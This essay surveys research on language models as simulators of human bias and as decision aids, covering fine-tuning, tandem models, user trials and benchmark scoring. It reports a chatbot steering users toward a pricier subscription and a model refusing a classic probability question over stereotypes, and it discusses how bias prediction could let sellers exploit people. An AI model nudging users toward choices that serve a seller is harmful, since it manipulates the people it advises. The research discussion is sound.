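Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's performance stayed stable on standard machine-learning benchmarks and improved on some. That's reassuring about its general ability, but those benchmarks don't measure whether it would give more biased advice. On a separate test with ten measures of behaviour, Centaur became more like people. That shift is desirable in a simulator but undesirable when the model helps a patient compare treatments.

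As a simple safeguard, a developer can load the adapters for a simulation and remove them for advice. Because the original weights never changed, removing the adapters restores the original model's behavior, including any biases it already had. The role cue is then a software setting, so the model doesn't have to infer its role from the text.

Psych-101 consists largely of laboratory tasks, many of them long series of similar choices. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments that were closer to what a social scientist might want to pilot. On studies left out of the training data, their best model's predicted distributions were 26% closer to people's than those of the 14-billion-parameter model it started from, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. When the training data included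 other conditions of the same study, the improvement was 71%. So fine-tuning helps more when a researcher already has part of an experiment's results than when the study is entirely new.

The training reward also matters. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated patients, students and conversation partners to stay in character. They wanted to fix problems such as a simulated patient with depression becoming cheerful after a single reply. Their method reduced inconsistency by over 55%. The reward came from another language model, which judged whether each line fitted the persona or the earlier conversation. But a simulator of framing effects should reproduce the inconsistency of someone who responds differently to two wordings of the same problem, and training for consistency could remove it.

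### A base model that speaks and a supervisor that chooses

Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted play in long games worse than their base versions did. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should simulate people with base models. They call these *Persona Mixture Models* because a base model has learned from many writers, and its next line reflects all the kinds of person who might be speaking.

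The probability of a reply *u* after a conversation *c* is the sum, over every kind of speaker *z*, of *p*(*z* | *c*) × *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*). Suppose a cautious speaker would accept an offer 80% of the time and a bold speaker 20%. If the conversation so far makes both equally likely, the model should predict a 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% chance of acceptance. If a few more lines make the cautious speaker 90% likely, the prediction rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. A sample of someone's conversation can therefore narrow down the likely kinds of speaker without any description of that person.

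Base models sometimes go off topic and can lose track of what a speaker wanted earlier. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a *tandem model*, in which the base model writes several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model selects one. The instruction-tuned model has to copy its choice word for word, so it can't rewrite the reply in the style of a chatbot.

The tests covered seven pairs of open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, using forum discussions, conversations with chatbots, and planning tasks. One measure scores how closely a set of generated replies matches a set of human ones, from 0 to 1. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections of text. The tandem model scored almost the same, and the instruction-tuned models scored substantially lower.

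In a travel-planning task, instruction-tuned models were unrealistic partly because they stated too many wishes at once. The simulated traveller had a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the agent asked how the traveller was doing, the human participant and the base model briefly said they were fine, while the instruction-tuned model immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Instruction-tuned simulators expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

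On another task, the researchers compared sequences of conversational moves, such as requesting information and then thanking someone. They measured the distance from human sequences of three moves, with 0 meaning identical. The tandem model did best at 0.280. Base models scored about 0.33, between one instruction-tuned model at 0.321 and another at 0.346. For this kind of realism, the supervisor seems to have helped more than the choice of a base model.

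A more careful prompt might have narrowed the gap. The instruction-tuned models received the conversation and a short instruction to continue as the user, while the tandem's supervisor worked through a plan or a list of criteria.

### Would a tandem keep human errors?

A model can converse realistically without making realistic choices. Kang and colleagues note that text mostly records what people say, and that people often don't do what they say they will. They suggest asking simulated people what they just did instead of what they would do.

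A supervisor might also remove errors that a simulator should reproduce. Suppose 60% of the base model's candidate replies contain a human bias, and the supervisor takes the first reply it finds acceptable. If it rejects half of the biased replies because they look like mistakes, and accepts all the unbiased ones, the bias appears in 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or 43%, of the final replies instead of 60%. This happens even if the supervisor copies the replies word for word, because the distortion comes from the selection.

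Base models have a related weakness. Kang and colleagues say that these models reproduce many typical false beliefs and wrong methods, but usually less often than people do, since it's hard to keep any model from using facts it has learned. They are exploring a supervisor that estimates how likely a given person is to know a fact and lets the base model use it with that probability, so the method's accuracy would depend on those estimates. For Pew's question about freedom of the press, the supervisor would have to let only about half of the simulated adults know the answer.

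### One model or two?

| Option | Evidence of closeness to people | Control over a bias | Main cost | Risk of carry-over | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbered prompt | None from CoBRA | Wide range, uneven steps | Very little | The model may misread or ignore the cue | Any model |
| Steering | None from CoBRA | Smooth, but needs human data to set the level | Finding a direction for each bias | None from the steering when λ is zero | Open weights |
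| Fine-tuning on human choices | Better predictions for new people and some new experiments | No separate dial for each bias | A large human dataset and training | None from the adapters once removed | Open weights |
| Base model with supervisor | More realistic conversation, choices untested | Indirect, through the supervisor's criteria | Two models and several candidates per reply | The supervisor may filter out human errors | A base model's weights |

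The numbered prompt is the practical choice for a researcher who only has access to a closed model, but its results need to be checked against human responses. Fine-tuning has the strongest support when the researcher has open weights and plenty of human data on similar tasks.

Using two models is the most direct way to separate the roles. A research tool can call the simulator and a health app can call the adviser, so neither model has to infer its role from the wording of a question. But each request still has to go to the right model, and software that chooses the model from the user's words can misinterpret them just as a single model would.

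Two full models also need more memory than one, and a tandem with eight candidates generates eight replies for each one it uses. Removable adapters provide much of the same separation and add only 0.15% more parameters. But if the simulator should be a base model and the adviser a post-trained one, the developer needs both sets of weights.

CoBRA compared prompts, steering and fine-tuning on the same index, but did not compare the results with people. Studies compared Centaur and the models of Kolluri and colleagues with people, but not with a model whose steering strength had been set using human answers. Kang and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and tandem models on conversation, but did not test framing or any other bias. None of these studies trained a single model both to simulate people and to aid decisions, with a label for each role, and tested it against two separate models.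 A fair test would start every option from the same model family, use the original disease problem along with new items and new human answers, and measure the bias effect in both roles.

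## Does a decision aid need an accurate model of human bias?

A decision aid can often find the right answer without any model of human bias, but helping people make a good decision with that answer requires some ability to predict how they will react to it. Current models often predict correctly that a bias will appear, but they misjudge its size and can barely predict how it differs between users.

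So far, an aid has passed if its recommendation stayed the same under different wordings. But the user makes the decision, and may misread or ignore a sound recommendation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the quality of models' answers and the quality of users' decisions. Participants were 1,298 UK adults who read short medical scenarios, then judged which conditions might explain the symptoms and how urgently to seek help. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

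Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's. So more of the loss came after the model made its suggestions than before. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, and participants' final lists were barely more accurate, at 39%.

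Cognitive bias doesn't explain all of this. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. A decision aid needs to anticipate such omissions as well as errors of judgement. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at eliciting the missing details.

### The cost of the wrong words

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *rhetorical misalignment* for the part of this problem that comes from wording. It compares two readers of the same message. Let ℓ be the way an AI words its information. A rational reader, who applies Bayes' law and maximises expected payoff, receives an average payoff of R\*(ℓ), and the actual reader receives an average of R(ℓ). Rhetorical misalignment occurs when R(ℓ) < R\*(ℓ), and the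 difference is the average payoff lost.

Suppose a treatment scores 10 points if it works and −10 if it fails, and leaving the patient untreated scores 0. It works for half of all patients, so a doctor with no further information averages 0 whatever she does. She then learns from an AI which of two equally common groups each patient belongs to. The treatment works for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. A rational doctor treats only the first group, gaining 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points per treated patient, or 2 points averaged over everyone. If the AI's emphasis on failures scares her out of treating half of the first group, she averages 1 point and loses half the value of the information.

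Calculating R\*(ℓ) requires only the probabilities and payoffs, but calculating R(ℓ) requires predicting what this doctor will do after reading particular words. An aid that chooses its wording to get the best decision must therefore also simulate the doctor.

But the definition is so strict that if no wording could raise this doctor's average above 1.5, every possible message would count as misaligned. A developer would learn more by comparing R(ℓ) with the best result any practical wording achieves.

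Cheng and colleagues looked for such harm in 939 answers to US medical licensing questions, from 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each person answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change the answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. But people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.81% of cases, ranging from zero with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% with a small open model.

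In 19 cases, people switched to a wrong answer even though the model's own answer was right. The wording of the analysis might explain this, but the experiment didn't compare different wordings of the same analysis. The researchers also read people's explanations for changing their answers and found authority bias most often, in 58.9% of the cases they could classify. But deferring to the AI isn't clearly a mistake, since the models were right in 65% of cases and people were right in under half before seeing the analysis.

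A second experiment tried to hold the facts constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed 363 exam questions, and language models split its analysis into single claims and rewrote them neutrally. Each of the eight models then wrote advice from the same claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 simulated both a rational reader and a biased reader of this advice. It was instructed to apply Bayesian reasoning as the rational reader, and to show anchoring, loss aversion and other biases as the biased one.

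| Model that wrote the advice | Rational reader correct | Biased reader correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 76.8% | 71.0% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that language alone can change decisions, mainly when a small model writes the advice. But the rational reader's accuracy also varied, from 76.8% to 93.6% in the table, and it should have stayed the same if every text conveyed the same facts. The smaller models may have dropped or garbled some of the claims.

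The simulated readers are questionable too. A language model separately checked each reader's reasoning for the bias under test. It found the bias 91% to 94% of the time in the biased reader, but also 69% to 87% of the time in the rational one. No people read these texts, so the experiment can't show how much the wording would matter to a real doctor.

### The Behavioural Insights Team trial

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies psychology to policy, tested AI advice in an August 2025 trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and US, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no AI. A second could consult a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth had to use a version that BIT had instructed to ask reflective questions instead of giving answers.

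There was one task for each of four biases:

- **Sunk cost:** Participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a library offered a better room free. They had already paid the hotel either $300 or $30.
- **Outcome bias:** A taxi driver took the route that makes drivers late 11% of the time instead of 15%. The passenger either caught or missed a flight, and participants chose the route for the next trip.
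- **Anchoring:** Participants saw 100 or 50,000 as a random number, then estimated how many babies are born in the US each day. The answer is about 9,900.
- **Decoy effect:** Participants chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online one for $125. Half also saw a decoy, print alone for $125.

The table shows the size of each bias. For the decoy effect, this is how much the share of people choosing the $59 subscription fell when the decoy was present. An asterisk marks a difference from the group without AI that was statistically significant in BIT's regressions.

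| Bias | No AI | Optional chat | Required chat | Reflective chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk cost, points | 29 | 23 | 16* | 24 |
| Outcome bias, points | 32 | 26 | 10* | 25 |
| Anchoring, shift in median estimate | 24,000 | 10,000* | 2,000* | 20,000 |
| Decoy effect, points | 10 | 18* | 30* | 17 |

(For anchoring with the required chat, BIT's text gives 2,000, but its regression implies a figure below 1,000.)

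The required chat greatly reduced three of the biases. The chatbot could do this without a model of human bias, because each of these tasks had an answer it could give. The library was the better choice whatever the club had paid, 11% is less than 15%, and the number of births is on record. The sunk cost gap may not be purely a bias, since keeping the hotel would have cost another $270 in the version with the small deposit and nothing more in the other version.

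The magazine task has no such answer, because the right subscription depends on whether the reader wants a printed copy. In this task, the required chat tripled the bias. BIT doesn't know exactly why, but its user testing suggests an explanation. Without the decoy, the chatbot could describe the $125 bundle as a price anchor, making the cheaper option look better. With the decoy, it could correctly explain how decoys work and still recommend the $125 bundle as "the most logical choice".

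The reflective chat, which could also explain common decision traps, didn't significantly reduce any of the four biases. It had a clearer effect on a moral dilemma about killing one person to save five. Without AI, the share of people who approved was 71 percentage points lower when the killing meant pushing someone off a bridge than when it meant switching a train to another track. With the reflective chat, the gap was 56 points. BIT notes that Kantian ethics gives a reason to treat the two cases differently, so whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends on the moral standard used.

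The benefits didn't last once BIT removed the AI. On new sunk cost and decoy problems, the groups showed no significant differences. Dropout also makes the main results less certain. In the group without AI, 94% of participants finished, compared with 70% in the required chat and 65% in the reflective one. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions about who left, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

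### Predicting how a user will react

A decision aid could do more if it could predict when a user was about to make a biased choice. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether models can predict this from a conversation. They had 1,648 people chat with a bot and then answer one of six classic problems on framing or status quo bias. Some first answered easy questions about their preferences, such as their taste in music, while others had to compare several options and remember details about them.

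In a version of the disease problem, the framing effect rose from a Cohen's *h* (a measure of the difference between two proportions) of 0.205 after the easy conversation to 0.730 after the hard one. If the two proportions were equally far above and below 50%, the gaps would be about 10 and 36 percentage points. Status quo bias hardly changed. A designer could use this result without modeling any individual, by not asking for an important decision right after a demanding exchange.

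The models then answered as each participant, using the person's demographic details and conversation. GPT-4.1 predicted 48% to 63% of choices correctly on the three framing problems, where random guessing would get 50%, and 53% to 76% on the status quo problems. The conversation clearly improved its predictions on only two of the six problems. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text, accuracy barely changed, so GPT-4.1 apparently gained little from what each person had written.

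The models did better at predicting whether a group would show a bias. When simply told to act as a participant, GPT-4.1 was right in 9 of 12 cases and GPT-5 in 4. But GPT-4.1 greatly exaggerated the size of the effect. On the disease problem, its answers imply gaps of about 77 and 94 points, compared with about 10 and 36 for people. Telling it to be highly susceptible to bias reduced its score to 7 of 12, because it then showed biases that people didn't. An aid that corrected for the predicted bias would often overcorrect by a wide margin.

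An aid can also be wrong about what users want if it assumes that they choose rationally, as models tended to do in the study by Liu and colleagues. It can also be wrong about how much users will trust it. In the Rel-A.I. study, people read the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it 83% to 90% of the time when it sounded certain, and 6% to 15% of the time when it sounded doubtful. An aid that sounds more certain than it should can therefore do harm even if its best guess is the right one to offer.

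Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same questions to simulated users. The best model missed the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its predictions of how reliance differs between subjects, such as law and mathematics, were off by an average of 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu tested only open models, mostly from 2024, and had to reconstruct which phrases went with which questions.

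### Simulated users who test assistants

Developers also use simulated people to test and train assistants. One model plays a customer or patient, another plays the assistant, and software or a third model scores the result. This third use of language models combines simulating people with aiding decisions, because the simulated user should make human mistakes while the assistant should help people avoid them.

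A simulated user who is more rational than real people makes this test too easy. Suppose one assistant describes a treatment only by its failures, and another describes both its successes and its failures. Real patients pick the better treatment 65% of the time with the first assistant and 90% with the second. A simulated patient who calculates the expected value picks it 95% of the time with both. The test then overstates how well both assistants work and hides that the second is much better.

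The closest measured case concerns simulated users who were too helpful, which isn't quite the same as too rational. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The assistant, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing a customer. The simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and were less likely to complain. The study didn't vary these habits separately, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed to the gap in success rates.

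Training an assistant with such simulated users could make the problem worse. If simulated patients always describe every symptom, the assistant gets no reward for asking about missing ones. Many of the real participants in the study by Bean and colleagues left some symptoms out. The study also repeated the test with simulated participants, who scored better than the real ones and whose scores only weakly predicted the real results.

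Tests with simulated users can overestimate or underestimate how often an assistant succeeds with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) sorted retail tasks by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of US participants. On tasks where it failed all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of participants. Part of the underestimate could be due to chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20% in simulation has a 33% chance of five failures in a row.

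The average gap between simulated and human success rates was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), at 20.3 points, than for speakers of Standard American English, at 11.7 points. A developer who relied on simulated users would therefore judge less accurately how well the assistant served AAVE speakers.

A simulated user can also fail because it loses track of its task, and evaluators may then blame the assistant. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated traveller lists of bookings to try in a fixed order. It completed 62.8% of the workflows correctly when the assistant's replies were minimal, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. Making the simulated user keep a record of its progress raised both figures to about 95%. This makes it more dependable for testing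 but not necessarily more realistic, since real travellers also forget things.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. They also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic with a prompt based on their findings. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

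### Knowing, showing and using a bias

A language model's ability to describe a human bias and predict how strongly people show it is separate from whether the model's own answers show that bias. How the model uses this information is also a separate matter.

| | Meaning | For a simulator | For a decision aid | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing | Predicting how the bias changes people's answers | Needed | Useful when wording or timing matters | GPT-4.1 was often right about whether a bias appears, but not about its size (Pilli and Nallur) |
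| Showing | Giving answers that change in the same way | Needed | Harmful | The chatbot's advice seems to have changed when a decoy appeared (BIT) |
| Using | Choosing words or questions to suit the expected reaction | Not needed | Useful if it serves the user's aims | The reflective chat, the nearest test, reduced none of four biases significantly (BIT) |

Researchers often test whether a model knows about a human bias by asking it to show the bias, as Pilli and Nallur did when they had models answer as participants. This can underestimate or overestimate what the model knows. On SimBench, for example, the percentages that post-trained models wrote out matched people much better than the models' next-word probabilities did. For a decision aid, it makes more sense to ask the model for the percentage directly and test its advice separately.

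An aid that shows both descriptions of a risk, as suggested earlier for the disease problem, doesn't have to predict which wording would mislead a particular user. Someone still has to test whether each format works with real people, but only once rather than for every user.

### The risk of exploitation

A model that predicts biases well could also be used to exploit them. In the notation above, a decision aid chooses the wording ℓ that gives the user the highest payoff, and a dishonest seller chooses the one that gives the seller the highest profit. Both need the same prediction of how the user will react, so improving an aid's predictions of bias also increases the harm it could do if misused.

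Sellers could use very accurate simulators to exploit people's biases. This is a serious objection to releasing them, but withholding them would offer limited protection. A seller doesn't need to understand a bias to profit from it, because sales figures show which wording works. It is harder to tell whether a decision aid has worked, because what the user really wanted is harder to observe than a sale. Good predictions may therefore matter more to an honest adviser than to a dishonest seller.

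BIT's magazine task shows that advice can unintentionally strengthen a bias that benefits a seller. With the decoy present, about 68% of people without AI chose the $59 subscription, compared with about 55% of those required to chat with the AI. If these had been real purchases, the chatbot's advice would have earned the publisher about $865 more per 100 customers.

Accurate predictions about individuals would be more dangerous, because a seller could use them to pick the trick most likely to work on each customer. The models Pilli and Nallur tested predicted individuals poorly, which suggests that those models couldn't pick tricks well from a short chat, but Pilli and Nallur didn't ask any model to exploit a bias. A system with a customer's full purchase history and the ability to try many offers might do much better.

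Testing only whether a model can explain human biases would miss the harm in the magazine task, where the chatbot could explain the decoy effect correctly. A buyer or regulator could instead give the aid to some customers and not others, with and without a decoy on the menu, and compare how much each group spends on things they didn't want.

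## How should a benchmark say which role it scores?

A benchmark for cognitive bias should state whether the best result is no bias or as much bias as people show, because models can rank differently under the two targets. In this invented example, three models answer a framing problem on which people show an effect of 0.50.

| Model | Framing effect | Error as aid | Rank as aid | Error as simulator | Rank as simulator |
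| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.45 | 3 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |

A model's error as an aid is its distance from zero, and its error as a simulator is its distance from 0.50. Model C is worse than model B in both roles, so users can reject it without knowing the role. The choice between A and B depends on the role. If the benchmark reports only that A is the least biased, the developer of a health app will choose well, but a psychologist who wants a silicon sample will pick the worst simulator of the three.

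### Four test suites

Several published test suites leave the role unclear or mix the two roles. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2025), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions. Each test has two versions, one of which contains the feature that should trigger the bias. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), Zhou, Wang and colleagues combined questionnaires, reasoning tests and games into scores from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational).

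In an earlier study, *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve classic reasoning problems ten times each. They judged separately whether each response was correct and whether it was human-like. The table compares these three suites with the "bias resistance" test described at the start.

| Suite | What it measures | Best result | Human data | Role claimed or implied |
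| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malberg and colleagues | Change in the answer between two versions of a decision | 0 | None | Decision aid |
| Knipper and colleagues | Share of answers not marked as biased | 1 | None | Mainly decision aid, with a mention of simulation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Rational answers to questionnaires, tests and games | 1 | Averages from earlier studies | Both |
| Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi | Whether responses are correct and whether they are human-like | Correct, with sound reasoning | Known biases, no new participants | Decision aid, through concern about uses such as medicine |

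### Prompts that conflict with the scoring

The conflict is clearest in the suite by Zhou and colleagues. Many of its prompts begin "Please act like a participant in this survey", which cues the model to simulate a person. But a model that does so and makes typical human mistakes loses points. The researchers say their results can help developers of both simulators and assistants.

Malberg and colleagues' prompts have a milder version of the same problem. They tell the model to suppose it is, for example, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company. The model could take this as a request for the best decision or for the decision a typical manager would make, but only the first earns a good score.

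Knipper and colleagues used prompts with five levels of detail. Some of the higher levels ask for answers that are "objective", "accurate" or "fair", which cues the decision-aid role. Average resistance rose from 0.610 at the lowest level to 0.655 at the two highest, so the cue may have made a small difference, although the prompts changed in other ways too. Each model's headline score averages all five levels, so it doesn't describe the model's behaviour under any one cue.

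The ranking reversal in the invented example also appears in real results. Zhou and colleagues published scores for six models and for people, who averaged 0.58, on 17 cognitive science tests. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Rationality score | Gap between averages | Average gap per test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
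| o1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's outputs | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Every model scored higher than people did, so ranking the models by how close their average score is to the human average exactly reverses the rationality ranking and moves DeepSeek V3 from first to last.

The last column measures the gap on each test before averaging, and it changes the order again. Qwen 32B, which ties for the closest match to people on the overall average, drops to fifth. Its errors run in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in the overall average. It scored 1.00 on a test of the illusion of control, where people scored 0.59, and 0.17 on a test of revising conclusions given new information, where people scored 0.56. This column is still only a rough measure of fidelity, because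 the human figures come from different studies and the tests include questionnaires about thinking style.

### Standards that conflict with each other

A suite that scores only the decision-aid role still needs a consistent normative standard. One question used by Zhou and colleagues offers an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50. Turning it down is a sign of loss aversion and lowers the rationality score, but on the suite's risk questionnaires, less willingness to take risks raises the score. A consistently cautious model therefore gains points on one test and loses them on another for much the same attitude. Neither result shows that the model would give bad advice, since some caution about losses may be reasonable.

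Knipper and colleagues also treat a preference about risk as a bias. In one example, a player can take 100 coins or accept an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average (0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50), so choosing the sure 100 counts as biased. This follows if the goal is to maximise the average number of coins, but a model advising someone who needs exactly 100 coins should recommend the sure option.

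Games raise a similar difficulty. Zhou and colleagues count defection as rational in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts ten rounds, and reward cooperation in one that never ends. Game theory supports both choices, since players in the endless game can always retaliate later. A model therefore has to defect in the first game and cooperate in the second to do well, so an overall score can't show whether it is generally cooperative.

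### When bad answers look unbiased

How researchers average bias scores can change which system looks most biased. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models and a program that picks its answers at random, which makes it inconsistent but not biased. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the sign gives the direction of the bias. The random program averaged 0.00 and the models averaged 0.13, so the program looked unbiased. When the researchers ignored the signs, the program averaged 0.54 and the models averaged 0.36, so the program looked the most biased of all.

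Signed scores can also cancel when averaged across biases. On average, the models scored 0.41 for framing and −0.42 for status quo bias, where a negative score means a preference for change. The two average to almost zero, but a manager using such a model would get advice that depends on the wording and leans towards change.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the best average of the 20 models both with signs (0.03) and without them (0.30). It also failed to choose an option in 33% of tests. Malberg and colleagues noticed this and suggested that its behaviour may not come from good reasoning. A reader who saw only the ranking could easily choose this model.

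Unrelated answers raise a model's score for resistance to bias in the suite by Knipper and colleagues. The researchers sort answers into biased, unbiased and unrelated, then subtract the share of biased answers from 1. If a model gives 30 biased answers, 50 unbiased ones and 20 unrelated ones, its resistance is 1 − 30/100 = 0.70. Without the unrelated answers, the score would be 50/80, or about 0.63.

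How a benchmark counts refusals can reverse a ranking. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 41.7% of runs, once objecting that a famous probability question about a woman called Linda contained harmful stereotypes. The smaller 13B version nearly always answered. Across all runs, the 70B model was correct 20.0% of the time and the 13B model 24.2%. Among runs with an answer, the 70B model was correct 34% of the time and the 13B model 25%. Both comparisons are useful, but benchmark designers have to state which one they are using.

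The formula affects comparisons with people too. In its most common form, Malberg and colleagues' score is the difference between a model's two answers, divided by the larger answer. On a seven-point scale, a one-point drop scores 1/2 = 0.50 if it is from 2 to 1, but 1/7 = 0.14 if it is from 7 to 6. A researcher therefore can't compare this score with a published human effect in percentage points, and would have to give people the same tests and apply the same formula.

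### Human-like answers and human frequencies

Even a separate score for human-likeness may not measure how faithfully a model simulates people. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted a response as human-like if it was correct and logically reasoned, or if it contained the error that the problem was designed to reveal. GPT-4 scored highest of the seven models, at 73.3%, mostly because it reasoned correctly in 69.2% of runs. Only 4.2% of its responses showed a known human bias. GPT-3.5 showed such biases in 21.7% of runs, the highest share of any model.

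The problems in this study are famous because people often get them wrong. A silicon sample that solved 69% of them with sound reasoning would probably be far too successful to represent people. The study's categories record whether a person might give a particular answer, but a simulator has to give that answer about as often as people do. The three-way sorting by Bini and colleagues has the same limitation.

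Both studies found that some errors are unlike human ones, which a single accuracy score would not show. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, most incorrect responses were of this kind. Such errors are bad for both simulation and advice, so separating them from human-like errors helps both groups of users.

The researchers also ran each problem ten times at the models' default settings and found that a model's answers to the same problem could differ greatly. Malberg and colleagues instead used the setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible, which is reasonable for measuring how one answer changes with the wording but provides almost no information about the spread of a model's answers.

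### Has the model recognised the experiment?

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted how often each model named the problem it was solving. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about a game show, in nine of ten runs with the classic wording and in none with a version rewritten to be easier for people. Naming the puzzle is a useful warning sign that a model has recognised it, but a model can recognise a puzzle without naming it.

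Zhou and colleagues changed names and numbers in three well-known tests and compared the scores. GPT-4o scored 0.882 both times, and most other models' scores changed little. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half. The answer is day 47. The new version uses 24 days, so the answer is day 23. This change rules out simple recall of the number 47, but a model that has memorized the puzzle can still pass by subtracting one day, without any general resistance to misleading questions.

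The replication profiles in PsyAgentBench are a stronger check because they vary both the name and the content of an experiment. Such checks matter most for the simulator role, because a decision aid that recognises a trap and avoids it has still given good advice. The aid may still fail, however, when the trap appears in an unfamiliar form.

### A role statement

Benchmark developers could prevent most of these misunderstandings by putting a short *role statement* next to the scores. The table lists eight proposed items for this statement, filled in for the 17 cognitive science tests by Zhou and colleagues.

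| Item | What to report | Entry for the 17 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Simulator, decision aid, both with separate scores, or neither | Decision aid according to the scoring, both according to the researchers |
| Target | The normative standard, or the human baseline with its population and date | Correct answers on reasoning tests and high self-ratings on questionnaires; human averages from various earlier studies for comparison |
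| Role cue | The exact instruction, persona, setting or weights | An instruction to act like a survey participant |
| Formula | How answers become a score, and which value is best | Average of 17 scores from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best |
| Spread | Variation across runs and simulated people, next to the human spread | One score per test, no spread |
| Refusals | How many there were and how they affect the score | No rule in the paper |
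| Recognition | How the developers checked for familiar experiments | New names or numbers in one of the 17 tests |
| Unsupported conclusions | What users should not infer | That a high scorer simulates people well, or that users will decide better with its help |

A reader can see the conflict from the first and third entries alone. The developers could resolve it by keeping the scoring and asking the model for the best answer. Or they could keep the instruction to act like a participant, give the same tests to a named group of people, and score how far the model's answers are from theirs. The second option costs much more because it needs new human data.

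The last item matters even when all the others are satisfied. Users can still decide badly when a model's answers are free of bias, as in the medical study where participants often failed to use correct suggestions. A model that matches American students on one framing problem may not match older adults, or the same students on another problem.

### Guidance on validity and reporting

The role statement applies general advice about benchmarks to a case where opposite results can both be good. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. They examined *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, 53.4% gave evidence of validity and 32.4% compared models with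 a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In their checklist, they advise developers to define precisely what they are measuring, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately. Developers of a bias benchmark could follow this advice and still confuse its users. "The change in answers between two equivalent wordings" precisely defines a framing effect, but it doesn't determine whether 0 or 50 points is the better result. The same measurement can be valid evidence that a model resists framing without being evidence that it responds to framing as people do.

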